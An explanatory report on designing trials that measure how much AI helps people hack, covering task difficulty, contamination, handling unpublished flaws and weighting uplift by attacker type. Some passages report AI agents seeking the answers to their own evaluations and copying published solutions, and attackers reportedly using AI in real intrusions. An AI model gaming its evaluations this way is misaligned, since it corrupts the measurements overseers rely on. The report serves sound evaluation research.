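Expert opinion does not reliably predict success rates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the main laboratory workflow, in which case about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Specialists and skilled forecasters surveyed in a companion study expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were 6.6% in the control group and 5.2% in the AI group. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

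Although the team had consulted experts and run pilot tests, it underestimated the difficulty of two of the three main tasks and overestimated the difficulty of the third. That third task, growing cells, was thought to require hands-on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, but 55.3% of the control group succeeded at it.

Such mistakes are easy to make with a small pilot. If two out of ten people succeed, the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%. If eight out of forty do, the range narrows to about 9% to 36%. A pilot for a hacking trial should therefore test at least a few dozen people on each important task, without AI and with the same time limit as the trial. People who took part in the pilot can't take part in the trial, because they have seen the tasks.

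I would aim for tasks that 20% to 40% of unaided participants can complete, and include a few easier and harder ones in case the pilot's estimates are wrong. For unreported flaws, this range may be hard to reach without small programs, which is a reason to include some, provided that some of the known flaws are in small programs too.

### Credit for getting part of the way

A participant who finds a flaw but can't exploit it has done more than one who finds nothing. Several practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended measuring performance on each part of a complex task, so that the trial still yields information when few people finish.

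The biology trial shows how measuring smaller steps can help. Its researchers set an intermediate milestone for each task in advance, but most came too late to separate people who had made a good start from those who had barely begun. The team later divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of these steps had a higher completion rate in the AI group. For each of the four tasks, the researchers' statistical model gave a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than if the steps had been fixed beforehand.

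Counting steps can mislead if some take much longer than others. In AISI's simulated company network, the best run in an early round of tests completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. Researchers could weight steps by expert time if they set the weights before anyone takes part. But an attacker who gets 43% of the way through a network may have stolen nothing, so researchers should report partial credit alongside the number of completed attacks.

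Another option is to let people continue after they get stuck. Everyone might have the morning to find a flaw, then receive its description at noon and spend the afternoon exploiting it. The morning would measure discovery, and the afternoon would measure exploitation for everyone, not only the few who had found the flaw. AISI has done something similar with AI models, testing them on each stage of a simulated attack separately. People who found the flaw early would have a head start in the afternoon, so researchers should still compare everyone in the AI group with everyone in the control group.

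The difficulty of a set of tasks also depends on how success is measured, so changing the measure can raise a result that would otherwise be near zero. In the NeuroGrid competition, no AI team solved every challenge, but about 73% solved at least one, compared with 46% of human-only teams, according to Help Net Security.

### Matching tasks to people

Apprentice-level tasks, or those with a SOLVE score below 4, are a sensible starting point for novices. Practising security researchers need practitioner-level tasks or harder, because they may complete easier ones without help.

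If novices get only easy tasks and experts get only hard ones, researchers can't tell whether a difference in uplift comes from the people or the tasks. Both groups should therefore also attempt some of the same medium-difficulty tasks. Suppose uplift is 25 points for novices on easy tasks and 5 points for experts on hard ones. If both groups gain 15 points on the shared tasks, the original difference probably came more from task difficulty than from skill.

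How hard a task is also depends on participants' experience with AI. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people who have never used AI might show little uplift, but could succeed after six months of learning to use it. A task can therefore be too hard for the AI group even when the AI could do most of the work. Researchers should record experience with AI separately from hacking skill, and give all participants some practice with the tools before the trial.

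### Tasks go out of date

A task's difficulty changes slowly for unaided people, but for people with AI it can change between the design of a trial and its publication. The best models AISI tested completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023 and about half by 2025. No model had completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert tasks.

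Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports an even faster change on private tasks built with SOLVE. Leading models' average success on the hard tier was close to zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. RAND's trial began that September. If a designer had chosen hard tasks in the spring because AI couldn't do them, and participants had been given the newest models, AI could often have done those tasks by the time the trial ended.

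A task's difficulty for an AI model also depends on how many tokens the model may use. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates how long a task they can complete. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate an estimate. On AISI's simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Researchers therefore need to state the model, its tools and its token budget when they report how difficult a task is.

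A trial should use one fixed version of a model where possible and keep harder tasks in reserve. Some old tasks should stay in each new trial, because trials with no tasks in common can't be compared. A difficulty tier is still useful after the best model can complete it, since participants may fail to get that performance out of the model and many attackers will use weaker models.

### Hard for people, easy for models

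Difficulty for people is a rough guide to difficulty for AI. Models have generally done worse on the higher tiers and on tasks that take experts longer, but individual tasks can depart from this trend. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task that AISI thought might take an expert 12 hours. AISI also finds that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. Irregular doubts that one scale can work for both people and models, and expects that separate scores for the two may eventually differ greatly.

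This makes it risky to choose tasks by how well a model does on them. Suppose 10% of unaided people can complete each of ten tasks, and an agent always completes five of them and always fails the other five. If everyone with AI simply used the agent's answer, average uplift would be 40 points over all ten tasks:

$$\frac{5 \times (100 - 10) + 5 \times (0 - 10)}{10} = 40$$

Keeping only the tasks the agent can do would raise the figure to 90 points. Keeping only those it can't do would turn it into a loss of 10 points, although real participants would probably stop relying on an agent that kept failing.

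Researchers should select tasks based on their relevance to real attacks and their difficulty for unaided people, then run the AI agent on those tasks to plan the size of the trial. They shouldn't also try to make known and novel flaws equally hard for the AI. An uplift trial is meant to measure the AI's particular advantages with each kind of flaw, and matching the tasks on difficulty for both people and the AI would remove much of the difference between the two kinds.

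## How can tasks be kept unseen by the model and the participants?

If a flaw becomes public after an AI model's training ends, it won't be in the model's training data, but anyone with a browser can look it up. Trials of known flaws can handle this by restricting what participants can read. Trials of discovery need flaws that nobody can look up, and the safest choice is usually to plant new ones. Unpublished flaws that already exist in software are more realistic, but researchers should use them only briefly and with the maintainers' consent, because delaying a fix for a trial would leave users exposed.

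### Three leaks

Suppose a trial in May 2026 uses the flaw in Larkview, the fictional image library. Its maintainers published a fix on 2 March and an advisory on 16 March. The AI model's training data may include a description of the flaw. A participant may look it up during the trial, in a browser or through an AI that can search the web. Some participants may already know about it because they follow security news or use the library at work.

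A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with a January cutoff can't have seen Larkview's fix, but one with a cutoff of 10 March might have, even though the advisory came out six days after that. Researchers should therefore compare the cutoff with the first public trace of the flaw, which for open-source software is often the fix. Some developers name only the month of a cutoff, in which case *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), a test of AI agents on 40 published flaws, leaves out flaws from that month. It couldn't classify any flaws for Kimi K2.5, because it had no first-hand source for that model's cutoff.

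Keeping the task secret is not enough. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways for answers to reach a model, and a private test set blocks only one of them. If researchers write a private challenge around Larkview's published flaw, for example, the advisory is still public. The paper names cybersecurity as a field where this problem is endemic.

Participants can also learn about the tasks from each other. If half of them take part in March and the rest in April, the first group may tell the second about the tasks. Researchers can rotate several similar tasks and ask participants afterwards whether they recognised the flaw. Asking beforehand would reveal which program to read about.

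AI agents have looked for the answers to their own evaluations, so researchers must store solutions where neither agents nor participants can reach them. They must also remove any answers from the copy of the program. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents judge whether a flaw is exploitable, removes the project's version history, which might contain the fix. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues suggest hiding random strings in places where an honest participant would have no reason to look. If a string turns up in somebody's work, researchers know the result isn't trustworthy.

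### A control group with a browser

Suppose a trial withholds the description of Larkview's flaw to imitate discovery. Without web access, 5% of the control group and 20% of the AI group would succeed, an uplift of 15 percentage points. Now everybody gets a browser, and half of each group finds the advisory. Of the people who read it, 40% succeed without AI and 60% with it:

$$p_{\text{control}} = 0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 22.5\%$$

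$$p_{\text{AI}} = 0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 40\%$$

The uplift is now 17.5 points, so the main result has barely changed. But 89% of the successes in the control group and 75% of those in the AI group come from people who read the advisory. The researchers would mistake what is mostly help with a published flaw for help with discovery.

Giving web access only to the control group would be worse, because it would compare people using an offline AI with people who could look up the answer. RAND's summary of its trial says that Aguirre and colleagues gave the control groups no AI, but it doesn't say whether those groups could search the web.

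Researchers can give both groups the same offline collection of web pages, saved before the first public trace of the flaw. This is better than banning the web, which is unrealistic because real attackers use it constantly for manuals and examples. For a known-flaw task, the researchers add the advisory and the patch, and state whether they include any public exploit. Building the collection takes work, and it will always lack some page that a participant wants.

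If the control group does get the live web, some of its members may use AI anyway. One practitioner who spoke to Paskov and colleagues expected more cheating in these studies than in drug trials, where people can't easily get the drug themselves. The practitioners' remedies include restricted laptops, blocked websites, monitoring, and an "amnesty" after the trial in which people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Some would also remove rule-breakers from the data. That can introduce bias, because those who cheat may be the ones who were stuck, and removing them would make the control group look better than it was. Researchers should publish the result with and without them.

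### How much leaks inflate scores

The best figures come from AI agents working alone on capture-the-flag challenges. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) found that agents solved 14.4% of challenges from competitions held between 2017 and 2023, but only 6.3% of the new challenges in five live competitions. Some of the gap may be because the live challenges were harder.

A second comparison kept the challenges the same. When Lee, Bae and Yun told an agent not to use any prior knowledge of the old challenges, its successes fell by 29%, from 49 in 360 attempts to 35. This drop could be due to chance, and the instruction may also have reduced the agent's use of ordinary security knowledge.

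Web search had a larger effect, raising an agent's success rate on the old challenges from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases in which the agent tried to copy the answer or use a published solution. The problem also occurs outside hacking. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the web contains answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one medical benchmark.

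Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, seem to find much less memorisation. They examined 1,435 attempts by six newer models at 240 challenges, and traced only nine of the 1,056 answers the models produced to memory. However, they checked only for remembered answers. If an agent remembers how a challenge works and then carries out the attack, the log shows a genuine exploit. Memory could therefore have contributed to well over nine of the answers.

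None of these studies involved people, and all used competition challenges rather than recent CVEs, so the percentages may not apply to an uplift trial. The direction of the bias is clearer, because a model's memory of the tasks helps only the AI group and so inflates the measured uplift.

Memory isn't always a fault in the design, though. Many criminals use flaws that are several years old, and an AI that remembers an old exploit would help them. Angulo and colleagues count earlier exposure as contamination only when it lets a model succeed without the ability the test is meant to measure. A trial about old published flaws can therefore include some that the model may remember, provided researchers report them separately from newer ones. *JavaVulBench* (2026) and *PentestEval* (2025), two tests of AI models, divide flaws by whether they came out before or after each model's cutoff.

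### The options

| Type of task | Could an offline model have seen the flaw? | Could a participant look it up? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw disclosed after the cutoff | No | Yes | Exploiting a recent known flaw; imitates discovery if researchers withhold the description |
| Newly written challenge | No, but it may know the pattern | Not unless it leaks | Imitates discovery, usually in a small program |
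| Flaw planted in real code | No, but it may know the original code | Only by finding the original code | Imitates discovery in a large program |
| Altered version of a known flaw | In part | In part | Adapting what is already known |
| Real flaw, found but unpublished | No | No | Imitates discovery closely |
| Open search of current software | No | No | Discovery itself |

Only an open search fully tests discovery, because in every other task somebody already knows that the flaw exists and can be found. The other tasks are still useful because researchers can give every participant the same flaw and know in advance what a correct answer looks like.

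### Flaws disclosed after the cutoff

Xiao and colleagues used patched flaws from January and February 2026 in their Windows tests and kept the models offline. This approach is relatively cheap because the vendor supplies the flaws and the patches. It also gives a fair picture of an attacker's position in the days after a patch comes out.

Suitable flaws can be scarce. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, only three of the 40 flaws became public after the cutoff of any model that the researchers could classify. With so few, a single unusually easy flaw could decide the result.

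Cheng and colleagues used 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. All became public after 1 January 2026, later than any tested model's training cutoff. The models had to find and exploit each flaw, so the task resembled discovering a new vulnerability, although attackers had already found them all. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, with eight attempts at each. Anthropic then published the dataset, so anyone can now train a model on it.

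Such flaws stay unseen only until developers release models with later cutoffs, which may take just a few months. Researchers can pick new ones for each trial, using a rule they set beforehand, such as taking every serious flaw that five named programs disclose in a given month. But this leaves little time to try the tasks on people first, so the researchers may find out too late that nearly everyone fails them.

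### Newly written challenges

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes 50 challenges that Google DeepMind developed with outside organisations. None came from a public challenge. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50, including six of the eight easy ones, but none of the 12 hard ones.

Writing challenges takes a lot of expert time, but the writers can choose the difficulty and run a pilot without time pressure. The challenges stay usable until they leak or become too easy. Sperisen and colleagues found that RAND's challenges became too easy within months of the trial.

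A new challenge may also follow an old pattern. A model trained on many solutions to challenges about forged login tokens may solve the next one with little new reasoning. Angulo and colleagues recommend preparing several versions of a task, with different names, numbers and irrelevant details, and reporting the score on each. If the model does much better on the most familiar version, it's probably relying on the pattern.

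Live competitions provide new challenges for free. Lee, Bae and Yun counted 192 online competitions from January to August 2025. But players often publish their solutions afterwards, so a challenge may stay unseen only until the event ends.

### Flaws planted in real code

In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs. The systems found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones in the August 2025 final, so even a trial with planted flaws needs a plan for reporting real ones.

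Access to the original code can reveal a planted flaw. If researchers plant one in Larkview by deleting a check, a participant can download the public version, compare the two, and see the missing line within minutes. An offline model might do something similar from memory if its training data included the library. Researchers can make this harder by putting the flaw in a feature written for the trial, or by making several hundred harmless changes elsewhere in the code. Using a less famous program also reduces the risk.

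Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, because a real flaw in a mature program has survived years of review and a planted one may not have been reviewed at all. One remedy is to have a few experts search the program for a day or two, then keep a mixture of flaws they found and flaws they missed. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that AI agents could produce new tasks, which would cut the cost. They also warn that if the agent making the tasks has the same biases as the model under test, the tasks will drift towards a narrow range of flaws.

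A planted flaw can stay secret for years, unlike a real one, because keeping it secret harms nobody. Planted flaws are therefore the best choice for most tasks in a discovery trial. They can still leak through the model provider's logs or the participants' memories, so the researchers should keep some in reserve for later trials.

### Altered versions of known flaws

It takes less work to change a published flaw enough that the old solution no longer works. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* does this by changing the goal. Agents must, for example, read eight bytes from a randomly chosen place in memory, and the target changes on every run. Copying a public exploit isn't enough, but the agent can still use whatever it remembers about the flaw.

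This suits questions about how well AI helps people adapt an existing exploit. It's a poor imitation of discovering a vulnerability, because anyone who recognises the program will know where to look.

Altered flaws can also help researchers estimate how much a model remembers. Suppose an agent exploits 60% of the original flaws and 40% of the altered ones. The changes may have made the tasks harder, which would explain some of the 20-point drop. If people who have never seen either version succeed 30% of the time on the originals and 25% on the altered ones, about five points of the drop are probably due to difficulty and the other 15 to memory. This is a rough estimate, since a change can add more difficulty for an AI than for a person.

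### Real unpublished flaws

The closest precedent is *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, which tested AI agents in five private software environments. Some contained flaws that the researchers had reported to the maintainers but that were still unpatched. The paper calls the environments ENV-A, ENV-B and so on, and withholds the test inputs and detailed scoring rules so that readers can't work out what the flaws are. The study had no human participants, which made the flaws much easier to keep secret.

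Anyone who finds a flaw in software that other people use should report it promptly, even if they are planning a trial. Finders usually give the maintainers a deadline, after which they publish the details. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team allows 90. The deadline is meant to put pressure on slow maintainers, not to give researchers time for a trial. If Larkview's fix is ready on day 20, withholding it until day 45 for a trial would leave every website that uses the library exposed for another 25 days.

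The trial also spreads the secret. If 80 people learn about an unpatched flaw and each has an independent 0.5% chance of passing it on before the patch, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{80} \approx 33\%$$

A confidentiality agreement can lower the 0.5%. It should forbid participants from using, selling or publishing anything they find, require them to report other flaws through the organisers, and end once the fix is public. But it can't make people forget, and suing somebody after a leak doesn't protect the software's users. The $80,000 price advertised for a WinRAR zero-day suggests that some flaws are worth more than a participant would earn from many trials. Researchers should avoid flaws that would sell for a lot or endanger many people, and tell as few participants as possible about the flaws they do use.

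Tasks can also leak through AI providers. When a participant pastes code into a hosted model, the provider receives a copy. Its staff may read the conversation if it triggers a safety alarm, and the provider may keep it or use it for training. That could expose the flaw and contaminate the next model. Researchers can avoid this by running an open model on their own computers, but it will be several months behind the best models. If they need a hosted model, they should get a written agreement that rules out training on the data, sets a date for deleting it, and names who may read it until then.

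Secrecy also makes the results harder to trust, because outsiders can't check that the flaw existed or that the researchers didn't change the scoring rules later. A published hash solves part of this. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it's practically impossible to make a different file with the same fingerprint. Before the trial, the researchers publish

$$\text{fingerprint} = H(\text{description of the flaw and scoring rules} + \text{random text})$$

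After the patch, they release the document and the random text so that anyone can recompute the hash. The random text stops outsiders from guessing likely descriptions and checking them against the hash. The hash proves that the document existed by a certain date, but someone else could still have known about the flaw.

### The chance that somebody else finds it

Older estimates of this chance vary. RAND's zero-day study put the chance that an outsider would find a given flaw within a year at about 5.7%. Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated in *Taking Stock* (2017) that people independently rediscover 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) still cites that paper. RAND studied flaws from a private stock of exploits, while *Taking Stock* covered flaws reported in popular software such as browsers and Android, where many people are searching.

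AI has probably raised these rates. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) wrote that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, now arrive more than once. He was replying to a Red Hat engineer who had seen several groups using AI report the same flaw before its fix was public. Others argued that maintainers should treat any flaw found with AI as already public. Another contributor saw little evidence of duplicates, having reported about a dozen flaws to one large project without being told of any. Bagnall and this contributor were both giving impressions, and neither gave a monthly rate.

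Two experiments tested whether AI models could find flaws that other AI systems had already found. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, gave ten cheap models the right files for 95 flaws discovered by AISLE's system. The best model found 65 of them over four passes. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript programs but only 31% of those in C. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), the best of three public models found three of six flaws, succeeding in five of 18 attempts. Neither experiment measures how likely a stranger is to find a particular flaw next month, because a stranger first has to choose the program. But the results are a reason not to assume that a flaw found with AI will stay secret for long.

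If *r* is the chance of rediscovery over a period of *T* days, and that chance is constant, the chance over a delay of *d* days is

$$1 - (1 - r)^{d/T}$$

The table applies this to a four-week delay. Its last row is a guess at what heavy AI searching might do.

| Assumed rate of rediscovery | One flaw | At least one of ten flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% in a year | 0.4% | 4% |
| 20% in a year | 1.7% | 16% |
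| One third in 90 days | 12% | 72% |

Most people who rediscover a flaw will report it, so the table's figures aren't the chances of an attack. But the table leaves out attackers who already have the flaw and would keep using it during the delay. At the older rates, a short delay might have been defensible for an important trial. At the highest rate, someone would probably rediscover at least one flaw in a trial of ten before the trial ended.

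Zhang, Huang and colleagues point out that a flaw missing from public records may already have been reported privately to the maintainers, and they don't claim to have been the first to find the flaws that maintainers confirmed. Only the maintainers can see whether such a report exists. Researchers could also scan the program with a few cheap models and leave out any flaw that the models find easily. That would reduce the risk but bias the trial, because it would remove the flaws that AI is best at finding. It's better to have those flaws fixed at once and use similar planted ones in the trial.

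### A workable protocol

The safest way to use a real unpublished flaw is to run the trial between the report and the fix, while the maintainers confirm the flaw, write the patch and test it. If the trial never delays that work, the only added risk to users is a leak.

1. **Prepare first.** Recruit participants, build the computers, and rehearse with planted flaws before choosing a real one. Otherwise the fix may be out before the trial is ready.
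2. **Report in full.** Send the maintainers everything as soon as the flaw is confirmed. Ask about a trial separately, and make clear that the report doesn't depend on the answer.
3. **Let the maintainers set the dates.** They choose the release date as if there were no trial, and can cancel the trial at any time without giving a reason.
4. **Finish before the fix is visible.** For open-source software, this usually means before the fix enters the public repository. In Larkview's case, the trial would have to end by 2 March, two weeks before the release.
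5. **Run all groups at once.** Hold the sessions over a day or a weekend, on supervised computers with no outside connection except, if necessary, to the agreed AI provider. Rebuild the target for each participant so that nobody benefits from another person's progress.
6. **Agree when to stop.** End the trial immediately if somebody leaks the flaw or attackers start using it, or if the maintainers receive another report and want to release the fix early.
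7. **Publish later.** Report any other flaws that participants find straight away. Release the results, the document behind the hash and the name of the program only after users have had time to install the patch.

Maintainers may well refuse. They would take on extra work and some risk for a study that does little for their users, and many already have more reports than they can handle. Researchers could offer to pay the project or help write the fix, as long as the money doesn't depend on the release date.

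Flaws in unreleased code are a useful alternative. If maintainers find a serious flaw in an unreleased feature, they can leave it in a test copy for two weeks and fix it before release. Few people run unfinished versions, so a leak would do much less harm. These flaws are new and real, but they may be easier to find than some zero-days, which have survived years of review.

An open search of current software doesn't require researchers to keep any flaw secret beforehand. The maintainers give permission, everyone searches the same offline copy, and the researchers report each real flaw as soon as they confirm it. This is the most direct test of discovery, but most participants may find nothing, and those who succeed may find flaws that differ widely in difficulty.

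Even with willing maintainers, a few days is too short to test the hundreds of people needed for a full comparison of known and new flaws. Researchers could run the main trial with planted flaws and give a smaller group of perhaps 60 people a real one. If AI raised success by 30 points on the planted flaws and by almost nothing on the real one, that would be a reason to doubt the main result, though 60 people and one flaw are too few to show much more.

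## How does the task mix change conclusions about criminals and sophisticated actors?

The same trial results can suggest that AI helps novices more, experts more, or both equally, depending on how many tasks use known flaws. Researchers can avoid this by reporting uplift separately for known and novel flaws, then weighting each result by how much each type of attacker relies on that kind of flaw. Results on known flaws matter most for ordinary criminals, while an estimate for states needs results on both kinds. Even a well-weighted figure doesn't show how many people will attack or how much damage they will do.

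### Weighting uplift by attacker

An attacker's overall uplift is the sum, over all types of task, of how much the attacker relies on that type times the uplift measured on it:

$$U_a = \sum_k w_{a,k}\, u_{a,k}$$

The weight *w* is the share of attacker *a*'s exploit attempts that use flaws of type *k*, and *u* is the uplift on that type among people as skilled as that attacker. The weights add up to 1.

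Suppose a trial finds these success rates:

| | Known flaws, without and with AI | Uplift | New flaws, without and with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10%, then 40% | +30 | 0%, then 2% | +2 |
| Experts | 80%, then 90% | +10 | 10%, then 30% | +20 |

The result depends on the mix of tasks the researchers choose. If they had set only known flaws, they would report that novices gain three times as much as experts, while with only new flaws, experts would gain ten times as much as novices. With equal numbers of each, novices gain an average of 16 points and experts 15, so the two groups appear to benefit about equally. Novices gain more on average whenever known flaws make up more than 47% of the tasks.

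Real attackers don't all use the same mix. Let the novices stand for criminals who use known flaws in 95% of their exploit attempts, and the experts for state groups that use them in 40%:

$$U_{\text{criminals}} = 0.95 \times 30 + 0.05 \times 2 = 28.6$$

$$U_{\text{states}} = 0.40 \times 10 + 0.60 \times 20 = 16$$

With these weights, criminals gain much more than states, whereas the two appeared to gain equally under the equal mix. The weights, like the success rates, are invented. Criminals mostly use published flaws and states use both published and unpublished ones, but no public dataset gives the exact shares.

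Not all criminals are novices. An estimate for a ransomware gang with expert staff might combine the criminals' weights with the experts' uplift, which gives 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.5 points, little more than a third of the novices' figure. Researchers should therefore measure uplift separately for each skill level, then apply each attacker's weights.

### How much do the weights matter?

A weighted average lies between the numbers being averaged. In the example, the states' uplift must be between 10 and 20 points, whatever share of their attacks uses zero-days. The criminals' uplift could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points, but if known flaws make up 80% to 99% of their attempts, it stays between 24.4 and 29.7. People who disagree about the weights may therefore still agree on the conclusion, provided the trial publishes uplift for each combination of skill and task, since readers can't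 reweight a single pooled figure.

Researchers can also use the weights to decide how to assign participants to tasks. If the estimate of novices' uplift on known flaws is off by 10 points, the criminals' figure will be off by 9.5. The same error on new flaws changes it by only half a point. A trial meant to measure risk should therefore give most of its novices known flaws and divide its experts more evenly between known and new ones. That split would be a poor way to learn whether AI helps novices more with one kind of flaw than the other, so researchers have to decide which question matters more.

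Tests of AI models working alone can hide the same problem. In FrontierCyber, a test on real software and hardware, an agent may need to find a new flaw or exploit a known one, depending on the challenge, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one total per model for all 226 challenges. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

Suppose half of the 226 challenges used known flaws and half used new ones. If Astra solved 79 known and 7 new, its success rate would be 67% with the criminals' weights and 32% with the states'. If it solved 45 known and 41 new, the rates would be 40% and 38%. Astra would solve 86 challenges in both cases, but it would be far more useful to criminals in the first.

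### From uplift to harm

The formula gives the change in the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the number of attempts stays the same, the extra harm is roughly

$$\text{extra harm} = n \times U \times h$$

where *n* is the number of attempts and *h* is the average harm from each success.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $20,000, while states make 50 attempts and each success costs the victim $50 million. If AI adds 2,860 criminal successes and eight state successes, it adds about $57 million in harm from criminals and $400 million from states. The states' uplift is smaller but adds seven times as much harm. If a state's success cost only $5 million, the added harm from states would fall to $40 million and criminals would be the larger problem. The harm from espionage is very hard to put in dollars, so this comparison will probably stay uncertain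 however good the trial is.

AI could also change *n*. The criminals in the example succeed in 9.5% of attempts without AI and 38.1% with it. If AI attracts enough newcomers to double the number of attempts, successes rise from 950 to 7,620. This increase of 6,670 is more than twice the increase from the trial's uplift alone. A trial can't measure this effect because the researchers decide who makes an attempt.

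Another omission is that criminals can buy what they can't build. Suppose half of those who fail to exploit a known flaw can buy a working exploit, or buy access from a broker. Success on known flaws is then 55% without AI and 70% with it, so uplift is 15 points instead of 30. More generally, if a share *b* of those who fail can buy a substitute, the real uplift is

$$u \times (1 - b)$$

AI still saves the buyers money, but a trial that counts only successes won't measure the savings. Experts can also pass on their gains from AI by selling exploits. If one expert uses AI to exploit a new flaw and sells the exploit to 50 gangs, AI has helped those gangs far more than the novices' two points of uplift on new flaws would suggest.

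Finally, the example covers only attacks that use an exploit. In Verizon's data, 31% of breaches began with one. If the same share applies to the criminals in the example, their 28.6-point uplift on exploits contributes only 8.9 points to their uplift across all attacks. The rest depends on how much AI helps them use stolen passwords and deception, which need separate tasks.

### Which stage holds the attacker back?

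Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed their 50 challenges around whole attacks. They divide an attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to stealing or breaking something. For each common type of attack, they look for bottlenecks, the stages that attackers find hardest to get past. They consider the time, labour and knowledge each stage takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. Their challenges test whether AI could reduce the time, labour or knowledge needed at the bottlenecks.

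Suppose a state group wants to get into a well-patched ministry with a new flaw. It has a 10% chance of producing an exploit, an 80% chance of getting in unnoticed and a 90% chance of then reaching the data:

$$0.10 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 = 7.2\%$$

AI that triples the chance of an exploit also triples the chance of overall success, from 7.2% to 21.6%, while AI that guarantees success at the two later stages raises the overall chance only to 10%.

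Now take a novice criminal who already has AI's help with a known flaw. The chances are 40% for the exploit, 20% for getting in unnoticed and 50% for making money from the break-in:

$$0.40 \times 0.20 \times 0.50 = 4\%$$

Guaranteeing a working exploit would raise the criminal's overall chance of success to 10%, but tripling the chance of going unnoticed would raise it to 12%. A trial that stops at a working exploit therefore misses the stage where more help would matter most to this criminal.

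Bottlenecks can change as models improve. In early 2025, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the challenges on operational security, which included avoiding detection, but only about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI reported nearly the reverse for GPT-6 Astra. On 22 short challenges from Irregular, the model's average success rate was 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 52% for evasion. The tests differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But for the best models, staying hidden may now be harder than breaking in. That would limit spies, who may need to stay in a network for months, more than extortion gangs, who eventually reveal themselves to demand payment.

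Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods. They would combine the change in cost for each attack or bottleneck into one score, possibly giving more weight to those that are more common or more damaging. This closely resembles the weighting formula, but uses cost instead of success.

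Like an equal mix of tasks, a single basket describes no particular attacker. To decide which attacks were likely, Rodriguez and colleagues used Google's data on "advanced persistent threat" groups, most of which are state-backed, so the basket may suit states better than ordinary criminals. The basket will also go out of date. If AI makes exploits cheaper, criminals who now buy passwords may start using exploits instead. A separate basket for each type of attacker, updated regularly, would be better.

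Both criminals and states have used AI for much more than exploits. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the US think tank IAPS, describes a lone attacker who reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations in early 2026. The AI helped to scout the networks, adapt exploits and extract data. In under two months, the attacker took hundreds of millions of citizen records. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate 80% to 90% of an operation. These cases don't measure uplift, because they have no control group.

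### What would test a developer's threshold?

AI developers set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical, and describes two ways for a model to reach each.

| Level | What the model can do | Flaws involved | A suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Known or new; stolen passwords could also be enough | Break into a simulated company network with ordinary defences |
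| High | Automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | Known or new, but the model has to find them | Find and exploit a flaw without its description |
| Critical | Build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help | New only | Search current software with all its defences on |
| Critical | Devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets, given only a broad goal | Known or new, as long as the strategy is new | Attack a hardened network with no planted path, while experts judge whether the approach is new |

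Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind also judged Gemini 2.0 Flash by a broad standard that doesn't separate known flaws from new ones. They concluded that the model could neither carry out whole attacks nor significantly assist with high-impact ones.

OpenAI had rated its models no higher than High until August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra. The next month, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. A perfect score on *ExploitBench* could not have justified that rating by itself, because the test uses published flaws. On one task, Astra had the description and patch for a flaw but couldn't exploit it, so it took control using a different published flaw from memory. That result would be just as useful to a criminal, but it isn't evidence that Astra can find a zero-day.

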